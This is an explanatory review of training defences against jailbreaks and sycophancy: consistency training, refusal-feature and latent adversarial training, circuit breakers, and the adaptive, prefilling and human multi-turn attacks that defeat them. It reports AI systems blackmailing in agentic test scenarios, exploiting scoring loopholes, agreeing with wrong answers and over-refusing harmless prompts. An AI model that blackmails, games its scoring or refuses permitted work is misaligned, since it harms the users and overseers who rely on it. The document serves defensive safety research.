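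## Can a model be trained to answer alike when only the wording changes?

Consistency training pairs a plain request with a wrapped prompt, which contains the same request plus text that should not affect the answer, such as a role-play or the user's opinion. The model learns to treat the wrapped prompt as it treats the plain one. As with DETAM, someone must separate the request from the text around it, but only once, when preparing the training data. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) compared two versions of the method on four of Google's open-weight Gemma models and on the commercial model Gemini 2.5 Flash with its reasoning switched off.

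*Position* (2026) makes a broader case for such objectives, arguing that developers should specify how a model's answers to different inputs relate to each other, as well as what it should answer to each input. A model whose answers shift with the user's framing can look coherent in any single conversation.

### Matching outputs or hidden states

Bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), which James Chua and colleagues introduced in 2024, matches outputs. The original model first replies to the plain prompt. Training then makes that reply, y, more likely after the wrapped prompt:

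BCT loss = −Σₜ log π(yₜ | wrapped prompt, earlier tokens of y)

This is ordinary cross-entropy. What distinguishes BCT from other fine-tuning is that the model itself supplies the target reply.

Activation consistency training (ACT), which Irpan and colleagues introduced, matches hidden states:

ACT loss = average over layers and shared tokens of ‖h(wrapped prompt) − h₀(plain prompt)‖²

Here h is a hidden state of the model in training and h₀ is the matching hidden state of the fixed original model. The loss covers only the longest ending that the two prompts share, because training on every position made the model unstable. The loss doesn't use the reply.

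One of the paper's harmless prompt pairs shows how the two losses differ. The plain prompt is the question 2 + 2 with the options (A) 4 and (B) 5. The wrapped prompt puts a statement before the question that a maths expert usually answers (B). Suppose the original model picks A on the plain prompt but gives A a probability of only 0.5 on the wrapped one. The BCT loss falls as that probability rises towards 1. The ACT loss falls as the hidden states for the question and the options move closer to the values they had on the plain prompt.

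Neither loss measures whether an answer is correct. If the original model picks B on the plain prompt, BCT rewards B on the wrapped prompt whether or not B is correct, even if the model would otherwise have answered A there. Likewise, a model might refuse to explain how to kill a Python process but answer once the user adds that a program has frozen. Training on that pair would teach it to refuse both prompts. Irpan and colleagues avoided unsafe targets by keeping only pairs in which the model had behaved safely on the plain prompt, which requires a separate judgement of what is safe.

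Before training with ACT, researchers checked whether matching hidden states could help. They copied the hidden states from the plain prompt into the model's run on the wrapped one. Gemma 2 2B then avoided the user's wrong suggestion 86% of the time, up from 49%. Copying at a single layer gave only 65%. Some of the remaining errors may have occurred because the model could still attend to the suggestion while writing its reply, which ACT also allows.

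### When the plain reply is already wrong

In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) fine-tuned open-weight models to misbehave in particular ways, then applied consistency training and measured how the rate of misbehaviour changed. The table shows average changes in percentage points over 20 runs.

| Flaw | After ACT | After BCT |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiting loopholes in how a task is scored | −55.2 | −48.5 |
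| Broad misbehaviour learned from narrow harmful data | −17.2 | −17.5 |
| Relying on a spurious correlation | +9.5 | −13.2 |
| Agreeing with a user's wrong answer | +18.8 | +10.0 |

Both methods reliably reduced the first two flaws. Agreement with wrong answers increased, though for BCT the direction varied too much between runs to rule out chance. Irpan and colleagues had instead found that consistency training made models agree less. Africa and Mani attribute the difference to their starting models, whose replies to plain prompts often already contained the flaw. This is slightly puzzling, since a plain prompt such as a request for the greatest common divisor of 56 and 21 contains no opinion to agree with. But these models' replies followed a rigid template of validation and praise, which training could have carried over to the wrapped prompts.

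The test of spurious correlations most closely resembles the problem of surface cues in refusals. In the training data, restaurant reviews that mentioned ambience tended to have particular ratings, and the test data reversed this link. ACT reduced reliance on the cue in 6 of 20 runs and BCT in 14 of 20, but neither result differs reliably from chance. A loss that rewards agreement doesn't necessarily stop a model from relying on a cue it has already learned.

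Models also became somewhat more willing to answer harmful requests after consistency training. Their average score for harmful answers on StrongReject rose from 0.003 to 0.113, with increases in 489 of 494 runs. Most of these runs used other consistency methods, in which the model generates and selects its own training answers. The cause may be further fine-tuning itself, which can weaken refusals even when the data is harmless.

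### Effects on attacks and harmless requests

Irpan and colleagues found that BCT and ACT worked about equally well on multiple-choice questions. Gemma 3 27B avoided the user's wrong suggestion 67.8% of the time before training, 79.5% after BCT and 80.1% after ACT, with no loss of accuracy on questions without suggestions. But the suggestions in the training pairs were always wrong, so a model could have learned to avoid whatever the user proposes. Testing it on correct suggestions would show whether this happened.

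The safety training data paired harmful requests from HarmBench with versions wrapped in several kinds of attack. It included only pairs in which the model refused the plain request and answered the wrapped one, which left 830 to 1,330 pairs, depending on the model. The table shows how often a mixture of attacks, some of them absent from training, succeeded on ClearHarm, another set of harmful requests. It also shows how often each model answered harmless WildJailbreak prompts written in the style of an attack.

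| Model | Attack success, original | BCT | ACT | Harmless prompts answered, original | BCT | ACT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 54.4% | 2.1% | 16.9% | 95.2% | 92.2% | 93.3% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 71.3% | 3.5% | 13.5% | 93.3% | 90.5% | 95.2% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 88.8% | 33.7% | 72.4% | 98.1% | 92.4% | 100% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.4% | 11.0% | 56.3% | 97.1% | 89.4% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 67.8% | 2.9% | 52.2% | 98.1% | 73.1% | 95.2% |

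BCT blocked far more attacks than ACT, but it made Gemini refuse about a quarter of the harmless prompts. It also lowered Gemini's compliance with safe XSTest prompts from 89.5% to 77.9%. ACT preserved more helpfulness but let through more than half of the attacks on Gemini. The two sets of harmless prompts contained only 105 and 86 prompts, so small differences between methods mean little.

The training data probably explains much of BCT's over-refusal. Every wrapped prompt in it was harmful and had a refusal as its target, so the wrapping predicted refusal. A model that ignored the wrapping would also answer a harmless request inside a role-play, but the data contained no examples of this. Irpan and colleagues expect that mixing in harmless examples would correct the problem. They also found BCT settings for Gemini that reduced false refusals but made the model somewhat less safe.

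A comparison with ordinary fine-tuning suggests that most of BCT's protection comes from training on refusals of wrapped requests, whichever model wrote them, and that consistency itself adds little. Fine-tuning on an older model's safe replies to wrapped prompts cut attack success on Gemini to 11.2%, and Gemini still answered 87.5% of the harmless WildJailbreak prompts. The same method cut attack success on Gemma 3 4B to 3.9%, far below the 33.7% with BCT, but the model refused more harmless prompts than it did with BCT. BCT's practical advantage is that its training targets follow the developer's current policy without anyone rewriting them.

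A model can also learn to answer two wordings of a prompt alike without processing them in a similar way. On the multiple-choice task, BCT moved Gemma 3 4B's hidden states for the two prompts further apart, while ACT barely lowered the BCT loss. Training Gemini against attacks with both losses at once worked no better than BCT alone.

### Which part of the model to match

*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (Gautam, Shah and colleagues, 2026) added versions that match the states of feed-forward layers or the attention patterns of each head. Training on any of the three internal losses also lowered the other two, whereas BCT changed the model in a different direction. In multiple-choice tests, models trained with the new methods resisted user suggestions better than those trained with BCT. Only BCT worked against prefilling, and it removed all of the extra compliance that prefilling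 had caused. The internal losses had almost nothing to correct because they match positions in the prompt, which prefilling leaves unchanged.

Training a model to respond consistently in one situation can make it less safe in another. Gemma 3 27B tends to produce distressed-sounding replies when a user keeps rejecting its answers. BCT nearly eliminated these replies but raised attack success on ClearHarm from 49% to 87%. Gautam and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to stay calm and keep engaging, which is the wrong response to a harmful request.

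Their results also cast doubt on whether BCT reliably protects against attacks. After BCT on attack pairs, the attack success rate for the same model on ClearHarm was 51%, slightly higher than before training. Irpan and colleagues had reported that the rate fell from 76.4% to 11.0% in what appears to be the same model. The two groups used different attacks and training data, so the benefit may depend heavily on which wrappers the pairs contain.

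### Correcting the model's own replies

BCT trains on replies fixed in advance, so it never corrects what the model actually writes after a wrapped prompt. Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, address this with on-policy consistency training (OPCT). The model in training replies to the wrapped prompt, and a frozen copy of the original, which sees only the plain prompt, scores each token of that reply:

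penalty at token t = log π(yₜ | wrapped prompt, earlier tokens) − log π₀(yₜ | plain prompt, earlier tokens)

The penalty is 4.5 if the model gives a compliant word a probability of 0.9 and the frozen copy gives it 0.01, and zero if the two probabilities are equal. The average penalty over the model's own replies estimates the KL divergence of the model's predictions from the frozen copy's.

The researchers tested the method with an adaptive attack. For each defended model, they used reinforcement learning to train a separate attacker that rewrites harmful requests, then gave it up to 40 attempts at each of 83 new requests. The table also gives accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, a graduate-level science test, to check whether the models lost ability.

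| Model | Attack success, original | BCT | OPCT | Science accuracy, original | BCT | OPCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 95% | 16.9% | 0% | 40.9% | 39.4% | 43.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 100% | 12.0% | 1.2% | 57.1% | 16.7% | 37.9% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 94% | 0% | 0% | 62.6% | 3.5% | 57.6% |

These are strong results for OPCT against this attack family. The comparison with BCT is less convincing, because BCT almost destroyed the abilities of gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, and a model that can't give a specific answer to anything will also score as safe. Han and colleagues ran BCT for five to nine passes through the data, at ten times OPCT's learning rate, whereas Irpan and colleagues had used a single pass. Fewer passes or a lower learning rate might have preserved more ability. OPCT also weakened Qwen3-8B, which lost 19 points in science and 22 in mathematics. Those losses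 are hard to reconcile with the "minimal" degradation in the paper's title.

### Refusing without the refusal direction

In 2024, before this work on attack pairs, researchers tried to make refusals sturdier by changing hidden states during training. Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024), in *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training*, removed the refusal direction from the hidden states of harmful requests and trained the model to refuse anyway:

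loss = −p · (average log π(refusal | harmful request, direction removed)) − (1 − p) · (average log π(refusal | harmful request)) − (average log π(answer | harmless request))

Here p is the probability of removing the direction. Training changes the direction, so they recomputed it every four steps from 32 harmful and 32 harmless requests. The finished model runs without any edits to its hidden states.

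The method, ReFAT, assumes that attacks work by suppressing this one direction. In three models, Yu and colleagues found that successful attacks shifted hidden states the opposite way along it, and that restoring its usual value made the attacks largely ineffective.

| Attack on Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Original | Refusal training | ReFAT | Latent adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised suffix | 27.1% | 28.3% | 13.3% | 9.1% |
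| Rewriting by another model | 29.9% | 29.1% | 11.5% | 20.7% |
| Removing the refusal direction | 53.3% | 50.8% | 10.4% | 45.0% |

Refusal training used the same data but did not remove the direction, so the removal accounts for ReFAT's gains. Compliance with safe XSTest prompts stayed at about 97%, though the training data included 150 other XSTest prompts. The trained model still failed when an optimised suffix pushed it into another language or a very colloquial style. Yu and colleagues suggest this happened because the harmless requests used to compute the direction were too uniform.

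The *HARC* experiments later weakened the assumption behind ReFAT, because some attacks succeeded while the refusal direction was still active. ReFAT also doesn't specify what the model should use in place of the missing direction. If the model recognizes harm partly through that direction, removing it could make the model rely more on alarming words, much as penalizing one cue in the three-input example increased reliance on the other.

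### Searching for the worst change

*Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (2024) doesn't fix the direction in advance. For each harmful request, it searches by gradient descent for the change to the hidden states that most favours a harmful reply, then trains the model to give the harmless reply despite that change:

minimise over the model's parameters: average of −log π(harmless reply | hidden states + δ)

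where δ is the change the search found, within a fixed limit on its size. Nobody has to list surface cues, because the search can exploit any weakness that shows up in the hidden states. The method does need a harmless and a harmful reply to each request, and a set of ordinary prompts to preserve general behaviour.

In the comparison by Yu and colleagues, latent adversarial training did best against optimised suffixes but helped little when the attacker removed the refusal direction. Training against the worst small change evidently doesn't protect against every larger one. Latent adversarial training also needed 11 forward and 11 backward passes through the model per training step, while ReFAT averaged 1.5 forward and 1 backward. The researchers tested a published model that another group had trained, so differences in training data may have affected the results.

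### Breaking off a harmful reply

Circuit breakers act on the hidden states that produce a harmful reply. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, reasoned that an attack can disguise a request in countless ways, but the model must still produce harmful text for the attack to succeed. Their loss pushes the hidden states for such text away from their original course:

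loss = a · max(0, cos(h, h₀) on harmful text) + b · ‖h − h₀‖ on harmless text

The cosine starts at 1 because the new model begins as a copy of the original. The first term reaches zero when the new hidden state is perpendicular to the old one, and the max stops training from pushing them further apart. The weight b starts at zero and rises until it equals a, so training disrupts harmful processing first and protects ordinary behaviour more strongly later. The researchers removed the request from many of the harmful examples, leaving only the reply, because a safety-trained model would otherwise process the request as something to refuse.

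In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the average rate of harmful replies across nine attacks and plain requests fell from 38.1% to 3.8%. Under prefilling attacks, the rate fell from 84.9% to 3.3%, although the training data contained no examples of a model recovering from a prefilled reply. General ability barely changed, but the model refused 6.2% of ordinary user prompts, up from 2.2%.

When Zou and colleagues trained on one category of harm at a time, the protection carried over best to similar categories. A small classifier that read the hidden states and stopped harmful replies worked nearly as well as circuit breakers, which change those states. At the same rate of false refusals, average attack success over five test settings was 6.8% with the classifier and 3.1% with circuit breakers. However, nobody had optimised the attacks against the classifier.

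Later assessments were more cautious. *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (Schwinn, 2024) reached a 100% attack success rate by modifying an attack on the model's input vectors, which requires access to the model's internals. Irpan and colleagues criticised the reliance on curated harmful and harmless data, and latent adversarial training's need for an adversarial search.

### Who decides that two prompts have the same intent?

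The methods differ in what a developer must supply:

| Method | Pairs that keep intent fixed | Examples of harm | Hidden states during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| BCT | Yes | Harmful requests | Not needed |
| OPCT | Yes | Harmful requests | Not needed |
| ACT | Yes, with a shared ending | Harmful requests | Needed |
| ReFAT | No | Harmful requests with refusals | Needed |
| Latent adversarial training | No | Harmful requests with harmless and harmful replies | Needed |
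| Circuit breakers | No | Harmful replies | Needed |

Training methods need someone to sort harmful examples from harmless ones, whether or not they use pairs of prompts, but methods that use pairs also need someone to decide which differences in wording are irrelevant. In Irpan and colleagues' experiments, people chose the plain prompts, the ways of wrapping them and the filters. The filters could check whether the model had answered the two prompts in a pair differently, but a different answer is a mistake only if both prompts ask for the same thing.

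Fiction makes it hard to judge whether two requests differ only in wording. One of Han and colleagues' training pairs matches a direct request for a tutorial on selling counterfeit goods with a request about a character in a novel who sells them. The fictional version asks for the character's methods, so refusing it may be right. But a novelist could want the scene without usable instructions, and the pair teaches the model to refuse the whole request even when it could write a harmless version.

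Sometimes a small change in wording reverses the right answer. Han and colleagues also trained models to mention safety facts unprompted, such as that children under 24 months should not eat uncut cherry tomatoes. In their example, a user asks for a snack recipe with whole cherry tomatoes for a 20-month-old. Replacing "month" with "year" makes the recipe harmless. If a training pair treated these two requests as the same, the model would learn either to omit the warning for the toddler or to give an unnecessary one for the adult. After the training on safety facts, Llama-3.1-8B's score on harmless prompts from the same domains fell from 0.89 to 0.81, which the researchers attribute to over-refusal on a few facts.

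Language models can't yet reliably tell whether two wordings have the same intent. The two models that checked Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita's one-word swaps differed widely in how many they accepted as the same request. Wrongly matched pairs can also do real damage, as Alavi's mislabelled bird photographs showed.

A safer training set would also contain near-identical prompts with different intents, each with its own correct answer, so that the model couldn't lower its loss by ignoring every small change. The data for ReFAT and circuit breakers partly does this, since both include harmless XSTest prompts with alarming words. The attack pairs that Irpan and colleagues used for BCT and ACT include no harmless requests.

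## Does the protection carry over to other attacks, or does the weak point move?

A model that refuses requests because of what they would lead to should also resist attacks that were not in its training. Rewording, role-play and optimised suffixes change how a request looks, but the attacker wants the same harmful answer each time. Circuit breakers rest on a similar idea, and measurements by Zou and colleagues on Llama-3-8B-Instruct are consistent with it. When they prefilled a harmful reply, the defended model's hidden states diverged sharply from the original model's, starting at layer 10, before the model had generated any text of its own.

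The opposing view is that each objective protects only against the attack its designers had in mind. It may even make the model depend more on the cues that other attacks exploit, as the penalty on one cue did in the three-input example. Zhang and colleagues, who proposed Any-Depth Alignment, describe recovery training as an arms race between the depth of the training and the depth of the attack. They argue that refusals collapse once an attacker prefills more harmful tokens than the training covered, because instruction training favours smooth continuation while recovery training requires a sudden break. But the decline was milder in their own results, where recovery-trained Gemma-2-9B still refused about half the time after a 500-token prefill.

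A designer can also move the weak point on purpose, as *ShallowDefend* does with its written decision line. The paper compared the trained model with an untrained one prompted to write the same line, so any difference between them came from training, not the new format. It reports that training blocked an older attack, in which an attacker varies the sampling settings until the model gives a harmful reply.

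### What could tell the two views apart

One test is to keep a whole attack family out of training and see whether the model still resists it. *AttentionSwitch* (2026) describes a defence that learns which attention heads to select and how strongly to scale them. The researchers trained it separately on plain harmful requests, human-written attacks and requests with optimised text attached, then on all three together.

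| Harmful examples in training | Attacks rejected | Harmless prompts answered | Over-refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain requests only | 96.44% | 98.52% | 10.32% |
| Human-written attacks only | 98.32% | 97.00% | 11.12% |
| Optimised attacks only | 97.18% | 97.96% | 11.44% |
| All three | 96.58% | 97.68% | 10.08% |

Training on plain requests alone worked as well as training on all three, as one would expect if the protection rested on intent. But the rates are averages over attacks, so they could hide one family against which the protection is weak. The attacks may also share a mechanism. Yin and colleagues found that suppressing the refusal signal in just eight heads was enough to make Llama 3 answer almost any harmful request. If several attack families work by weakening the same few heads, strengthening those heads would stop them all without making the model any better at judging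 intent.

Prefilling and optimised suffixes both work by making the model's reply start compliantly, so recovery training's partial success against suffixes shows carry-over only to a closely related attack. Resistance to multi-turn attacks would be stronger evidence that the protection carries over broadly, because those attacks don't depend on the first words of one reply.

A model that resists an unrelated family of attacks may have learned to judge intent, or it may refuse anything unusual. Paired tests can distinguish these explanations by changing the cue and the intent one at a time. An adaptive attack can find weaknesses that a fixed set of prompts misses, because it searches for whatever weakness remains after training. Showing that the auxiliary term caused the resistance requires a control model trained on the same data without that term.

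Failures against other attacks need to be interpreted as carefully as successes, because a model can fail without relying on wording. An attacker may spread a harmful aim over several turns so that no single turn reveals it, and a model that correctly judged the visible intent of each turn would still help. An attacker with access to the model's internals may be able to overwrite an accurate representation of harm.

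### Which tests the studies ran

Each pair of figures below gives the result for the model without the method, then with it. Percentages are attack success rates unless otherwise noted in the cell, and a dash means there is no clear result.

| Study and method | Attack unlike the training data | Attack fitted to the trained model | Harmless prompts | Same data without the extra term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
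| *Safety Mirage*, unlearning with RMU | Transferred suffix, 5.5% → 2.3% | – | Refusals with "share" openings, 91.8% → 7.6% | "What" openings, 55.0% → 10.2% |
| Qi and colleagues, recovery training | Many sampling settings, 54.9% → 11.3% | Optimised suffix, 36.5% → 18.4% | – | Prefilling, 75.3% → 3.8%, in a later test by Lyu and colleagues |
| Lyu and colleagues, worst-case insertion | Rewritten requests, 7.5% → 1.0% | – | – | Insertions, 76.6% → 2.7% |
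| Yuan and colleagues, refusal at every position | Rewritten requests, 76.0% → 24.0% | – | XSTest refusals, 18.8% → 64.0% | Coding disguise, 86.0% → 21.5% |
| SafeKey, 7B model | Multi-turn, 44.8% → 37.8% | – | XSTest compliance, 77.2% → 70.4% | Six-set average, 25.6% → 17.8% |
| Huang and colleagues, head dropout in Llama 2 | Optimised suffix, 80% → 0% | – | OR-Bench refusals, 79.1% → 81.1% | – |
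| HARC | Requests hidden in code, 35.0% → 29.0% | – | XSTest refusals, 10.9% → 3.5% | Nested fiction, 9.0% → 1.0% |
| Irpan and colleagues, BCT in Gemini | Partly unseen mixture, 67.8% → 2.9% | – | Harmless prompts answered, 98.1% → 73.1% | – |
| Han and colleagues, OPCT in Qwen3-4B | – | Trained attacker, 95% → 0% | – | – |
| Yu and colleagues, ReFAT | Rewritten requests, 29.9% → 11.5% | – | XSTest compliance, about 97% for both | Optimised suffix, 28.3% → 13.3% |
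| Zou and colleagues, circuit breakers | Average over nine attacks and plain requests, 38.1% → 3.8% | Input-vector attack, 100% with the method | Ordinary prompts refused, 2.2% → 6.2% | – |

No row has all four columns filled. Most of the studies also tested harmful and harmless behaviour on separate sets of prompts, which is a weaker test than editing the same request into harmful and harmless versions. *Safety Mirage* came closest, because it changed the opening words of both harmful and harmless queries.

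In these results, protection often extended beyond the training examples, but unevenly. SafeKey's improvement was much smaller in multi-turn conversations than on disguised requests. HARC nearly eliminated attacks that use nested fiction but did little against requests hidden in code. In several rows, better protection also came with more false refusals. HARC reduced both successful attacks and false refusals, but its control lacked a KL penalty as well as the new terms, so the new terms may not account for all of the improvement.

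Whether the protection seems to carry over can depend on which training method is used for comparison. In Lyu and colleagues' results for 25-token passages in Llama 2, worst-case insertion training lowered the success of insertions by 73.9 points and of prefilling by 68.8 compared with training on ordinary refusals, so the protection seems to carry over almost completely. Compared with recovery training, it lowered the success of insertions by 15.7 points but raised that of prefilling by 2.7, so the weak point seems to have moved slightly. Recovery training is the more useful comparison for someone choosing between defences, and it had itself left the model open to insertions.

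Gautam and colleagues' training of Gemma 3 27B against distressed replies is still the clearest case of a fix for one problem creating another, because it made the model much easier to attack.

### Stronger attacks on the same defences

Independent researchers have attacked some of these defences harder than their designers did. Schwinn and Geisler started from the input-vector attack in the original circuit-breaker evaluation, which had succeeded 9.6% of the time against the Llama-3-8B model and 15.7% against the Mistral model. They raised these rates to 51.7% and 57.2% by improving the optimiser and its starting point. Generating several replies during each attack, and counting the attack as successful if any reply was harmful, raised both rates to 100% without further tuning.

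This result corrects an overestimate, but we can't use it to rank defences, because the same attack also succeeded every time against Llama 2, Vicuna and a Mistral model, none of which used circuit breakers. Schwinn and Geisler therefore call the attack a sanity check, and note that it assumes more access than an attacker would realistically have to a model whose weights are private.

Human attackers need much less access. Li, Han and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, gave experienced red teamers (people who test models by attacking them) only a chat window. They could not see the model's internals, prefill its replies or edit earlier turns. Each had up to 30 minutes per request, and up to three could try the same one. At least one other person reviewed each apparent success, which counted only if GPT-4o then also classified the reply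 as harmful.

The researchers tested four defences built on Llama-3-8B-Instruct on 240 HarmBench requests. They ran six automated attacks and counted a request as broken if any of them succeeded.

| Defence | Any of six automated attacks | Human attackers |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit breakers | 8.3% | 51.7% |
| Latent adversarial training | 10.0% | 75.4% |
| Decoupled refusal training | 68.3% | 87.9% |
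| Cygnet, a proprietary model with circuit breakers | 0%, from its developers' tests | 70.4% |

Successful attacks took between 12.6 and 17.3 minutes on average, depending on the defence. Results from automated attacks predicted the human results poorly. Cygnet resisted every automated attack, yet people broke it more often than the open circuit-breaker model. Cygnet's automated and human results are not directly comparable, because its developers may have used a different system prompt.

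This is good evidence that the original tests overstated the protection, but not that conversation length caused the gap. The human attacks differed from the automated ones in several ways: people carried them out, could use many turns, and could change the sampling temperature. Of the successful HarmBench conversations, 91.6% had more than one turn, but nobody tested how well the same people would have done with only one. Li and colleagues warn against a one-to-one comparison of human and automated attacks, partly because human attacks cost far more. They also didn't have the red teamers attack the undefended Llama 3, so the study can't show how much each defence helped against people. One red teamer thought latent adversarial training made the model only marginally harder to break than the ordinary Llama 3.

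The red teamers' written comments bear more directly on surface cues. Circuit breakers should be hard to evade by rewording, but one red teamer reported that the model produced gibberish only on certain terms, and that different vocabulary often got through. Another complained that a harmless question about what doctors do could produce gibberish as soon as the answer mentioned illness. These are anecdotes from an optional survey, and the second may concern a version built for the study's virology tests. Still, both errors are what one would expect if training had tied the circuit breaker to words common in harmful replies.

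The comments also somewhat support the idea that weak points differ between defences. One red teamer had used a tactic heavily against Cygnet, but it almost never worked against latent adversarial training, so they switched to another. But other tactics, including hiding a request in harmless text and building up to it over several turns, worked against all four defences. Those weaknesses probably didn't move, because none of the defences had removed them.

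The researchers separately tested RMU, the unlearning method that *Safety Mirage* adapted, by applying it to Llama 3 to remove hazardous biological knowledge. They gave the red teamers 240 hours in total to recover answers to 43 questions. The red teamers succeeded 25.6 percentage points more often than the six automated attacks combined. Unlearning had therefore left some of the knowledge in the model, and people could still recover it through a suitable conversation.

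In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) bypassed 12 recent defences with attacks adapted to each. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the original evaluations had mostly reported attack success rates near zero.

### Comparisons across attack families

A ranking of defences can depend on which attack the researchers chose. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) tested several safeguards against two attack families, a genetic search and a search directed by a language model. Of these safeguards, a guard model held up best against the genetic search, which got past it in 3% of attempts, but the model-directed search got past it in 19%. A prompt that primed the model to refuse showed the opposite pattern, with the genetic search succeeding in 75% of attempts and the model-directed search in 7%.

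The genetic search tried a median of 720 candidate prompts per request, compared with 24 for the model-directed search. That difference could explain why the refusal prompt did better against the model-directed search. It also makes the guard model's result more striking, because the model-directed search got past the guard more often with far fewer tries. Fifty-five attempts got past the guard with the model-directed search alone, compared with six with the genetic search alone.

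*CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) summarises two larger comparisons, one of 19 attacks against 9 defences and one of 9 attacks against 9 guardrails. Neither found a defence that was best overall. This is weaker evidence that the weak point moves than it may seem, because a defence can protect well against every attack family without ever coming first.

Results for each attack family are more informative than an average across families. *AlcaTRAz* (2026) describes a rule-based defence that needs no new training objective. It lowered the median harmfulness score in 21 of 23 attack conditions, typically by 3 points on a scale that goes up to 10. The exception among the dangerous families was a random-search attack, whose median score was still 8 because the attacker could re-optimise its suffix to work despite the small changes the defence makes to the input. Some of the other conditions were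 nearly harmless even without a defence, and a benchmark with more of them would have produced a better average for the same defence.

In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) compared the internal effects of three training methods on three models with 8 or 9 billion parameters: supervised fine-tuning, fine-tuning on reasoning that justifies the safety decision, and a form of preference training. Training on reasoning consistently produced a distinct kind of refusal computation. But no method combined the three properties they wanted: refusal that doesn't depend on a few fragile components, no loss of general ability, and safety behaviour that small edits can correct. An objective such as head dropout, which aims at the first property, would need separate tests for the other two.

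### Evidence from a frontier developer

The experiments so far mostly used small open-weight models. Anthropic has published evidence on carry-over in its Claude models, but it concerns training data and the character that developers try to give a model. This evidence is relevant to whether narrow safety training generalises, but it doesn't directly show whether the effects of auxiliary losses, such as penalties or extra prediction tasks, do.

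Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, studied fictional scenarios in which a model working as an agent could reach its goal by unethical means, such as blackmail. They first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the assistant behaved well, which reduced the rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When they generated the replies under instructions that encouraged ethical reasoning, and removed those instructions before training, the rate fell to about 3%. A larger dataset of this kind reduced it to about 1%.

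Training on scenarios like the test therefore worked on the test, but it did not reduce misbehaviour on separate automated audits. The production model Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on such scenarios, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test. However, it misbehaved in very different situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on them.

Training on another dataset generalised better. In its examples, a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives careful advice, so the assistant never has the chance to misbehave. About 3 million tokens of this data matched the improvement from 85 million tokens of test-like scenarios, and the resulting model did better on the broader audit. The quality of the replies mattered a great deal. When the researchers skipped the step in which Claude rewrote each reply to fit its constitution (Anthropic's statement of how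 Claude should behave), misbehaviour rose to 19%.

Kutasov and colleagues conclude that teaching the reasons for good behaviour can be more effective than demonstrating the behaviour alone. Kim and Kim's experiments with explained refusals suggest the same. Both studies changed the training text but kept an ordinary loss.

Two of Anthropic's other findings seem to show reliance on surface cues. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved significantly more often in a test scenario when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. The second finding concerns the reinforcement learning for harmlessness, nearly all of which used plain chat. Adding tool definitions and more varied system prompts to those conversations substantially reduced misbehaviour in the agent scenarios, even though the tools were of no use for the requests. The model seems to have linked some of its good behaviour to the chat format.

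Kutasov and colleagues consider narrow training sensible for a narrow problem, such as susceptibility to one particular jailbreak. They object to it when the failure is broad, because training on the test improves the score and so makes the remaining problem harder to detect.

Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update*, which covers the work of Anthropic's team, that alignment training often generalises poorly and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is a judgement from people who investigate such failures, and Lindsey offered it as a reason for a research programme.

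*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), from the same company's fellowship programme, provides evidence on the other side. AI agents devised training methods for ten failures, including deception and compliance with jailbreaks. The best methods also worked on a benchmark that the agents had not optimised for, in multi-turn audits, and in models up to 4.7 times larger. The agents optimised these methods on several benchmarks for the same failure at once, which may have discouraged fixes that suit only one test. The held-out tests still measured the failure that the agents had set out to fix, so they don't show whether the protection would hold against an attacker who adapts.

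Earlier training can also affect what a model learns from safety examples. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about a specification of how they should behave, then fine-tuned them on the same alignment data. Models trained on documents about different specifications could generalise from the same examples to different values. As in the three-input example, the fine-tuning data alone did not determine which rule the model learned.

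### A decisive test

A decisive experiment would start several training runs from the same model, with the same data and the same number of training steps. One group would use the ordinary loss and the other would add the auxiliary term. For each attack family f, the quantity of interest is

gain(f) = attack success with the ordinary loss − attack success with the auxiliary term

If the training term makes the model base its safety decisions on intent, the gain in protection should persist against attack families that were absent from both groups' training. If the term only blocks one type of attack, the gain should shrink towards zero against unrelated families, or become negative where the model has come to rely on some other cue.

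The comparison is fair only if both groups over-refuse at the same rate, which they did not in the later tests of SafeKey. Researchers could adjust the share of harmless training data in each group until the rates are about equal, measuring them on a separate set of prompts. They would then run paired tests on new requests, using some cues that the objective targets and some that it doesn't. A model that relies more on intent should change its answer less when a cue changes, and at least as much when the intent changes.

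The attacks should include rewording, optimised suffixes, text inserted at different points in the reply, and multi-turn conversations with people. Each automated attack needs a fresh search against every trained model. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) trained each method three times with different random seeds and reported the variation, which few other studies do. But it optimised one set of suffixes against the undefended base model and reused it on all the trained versions, so a method could score well just by making the old suffixes out of date.

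Every model should also be tested with the same number of attempts. If one attempt succeeds 10% of the time and attempts are independent, 20 attempts succeed 88% of the time, so a difference in the number of attempts can outweigh a difference between defences. Testing on few requests also makes the measured rate imprecise. Three of the attacks in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* used only 40 requests. A measured rate of 10% on 40 requests is compatible with a true rate from about 4% to 23%, compared with about 7% to 13% on 400.

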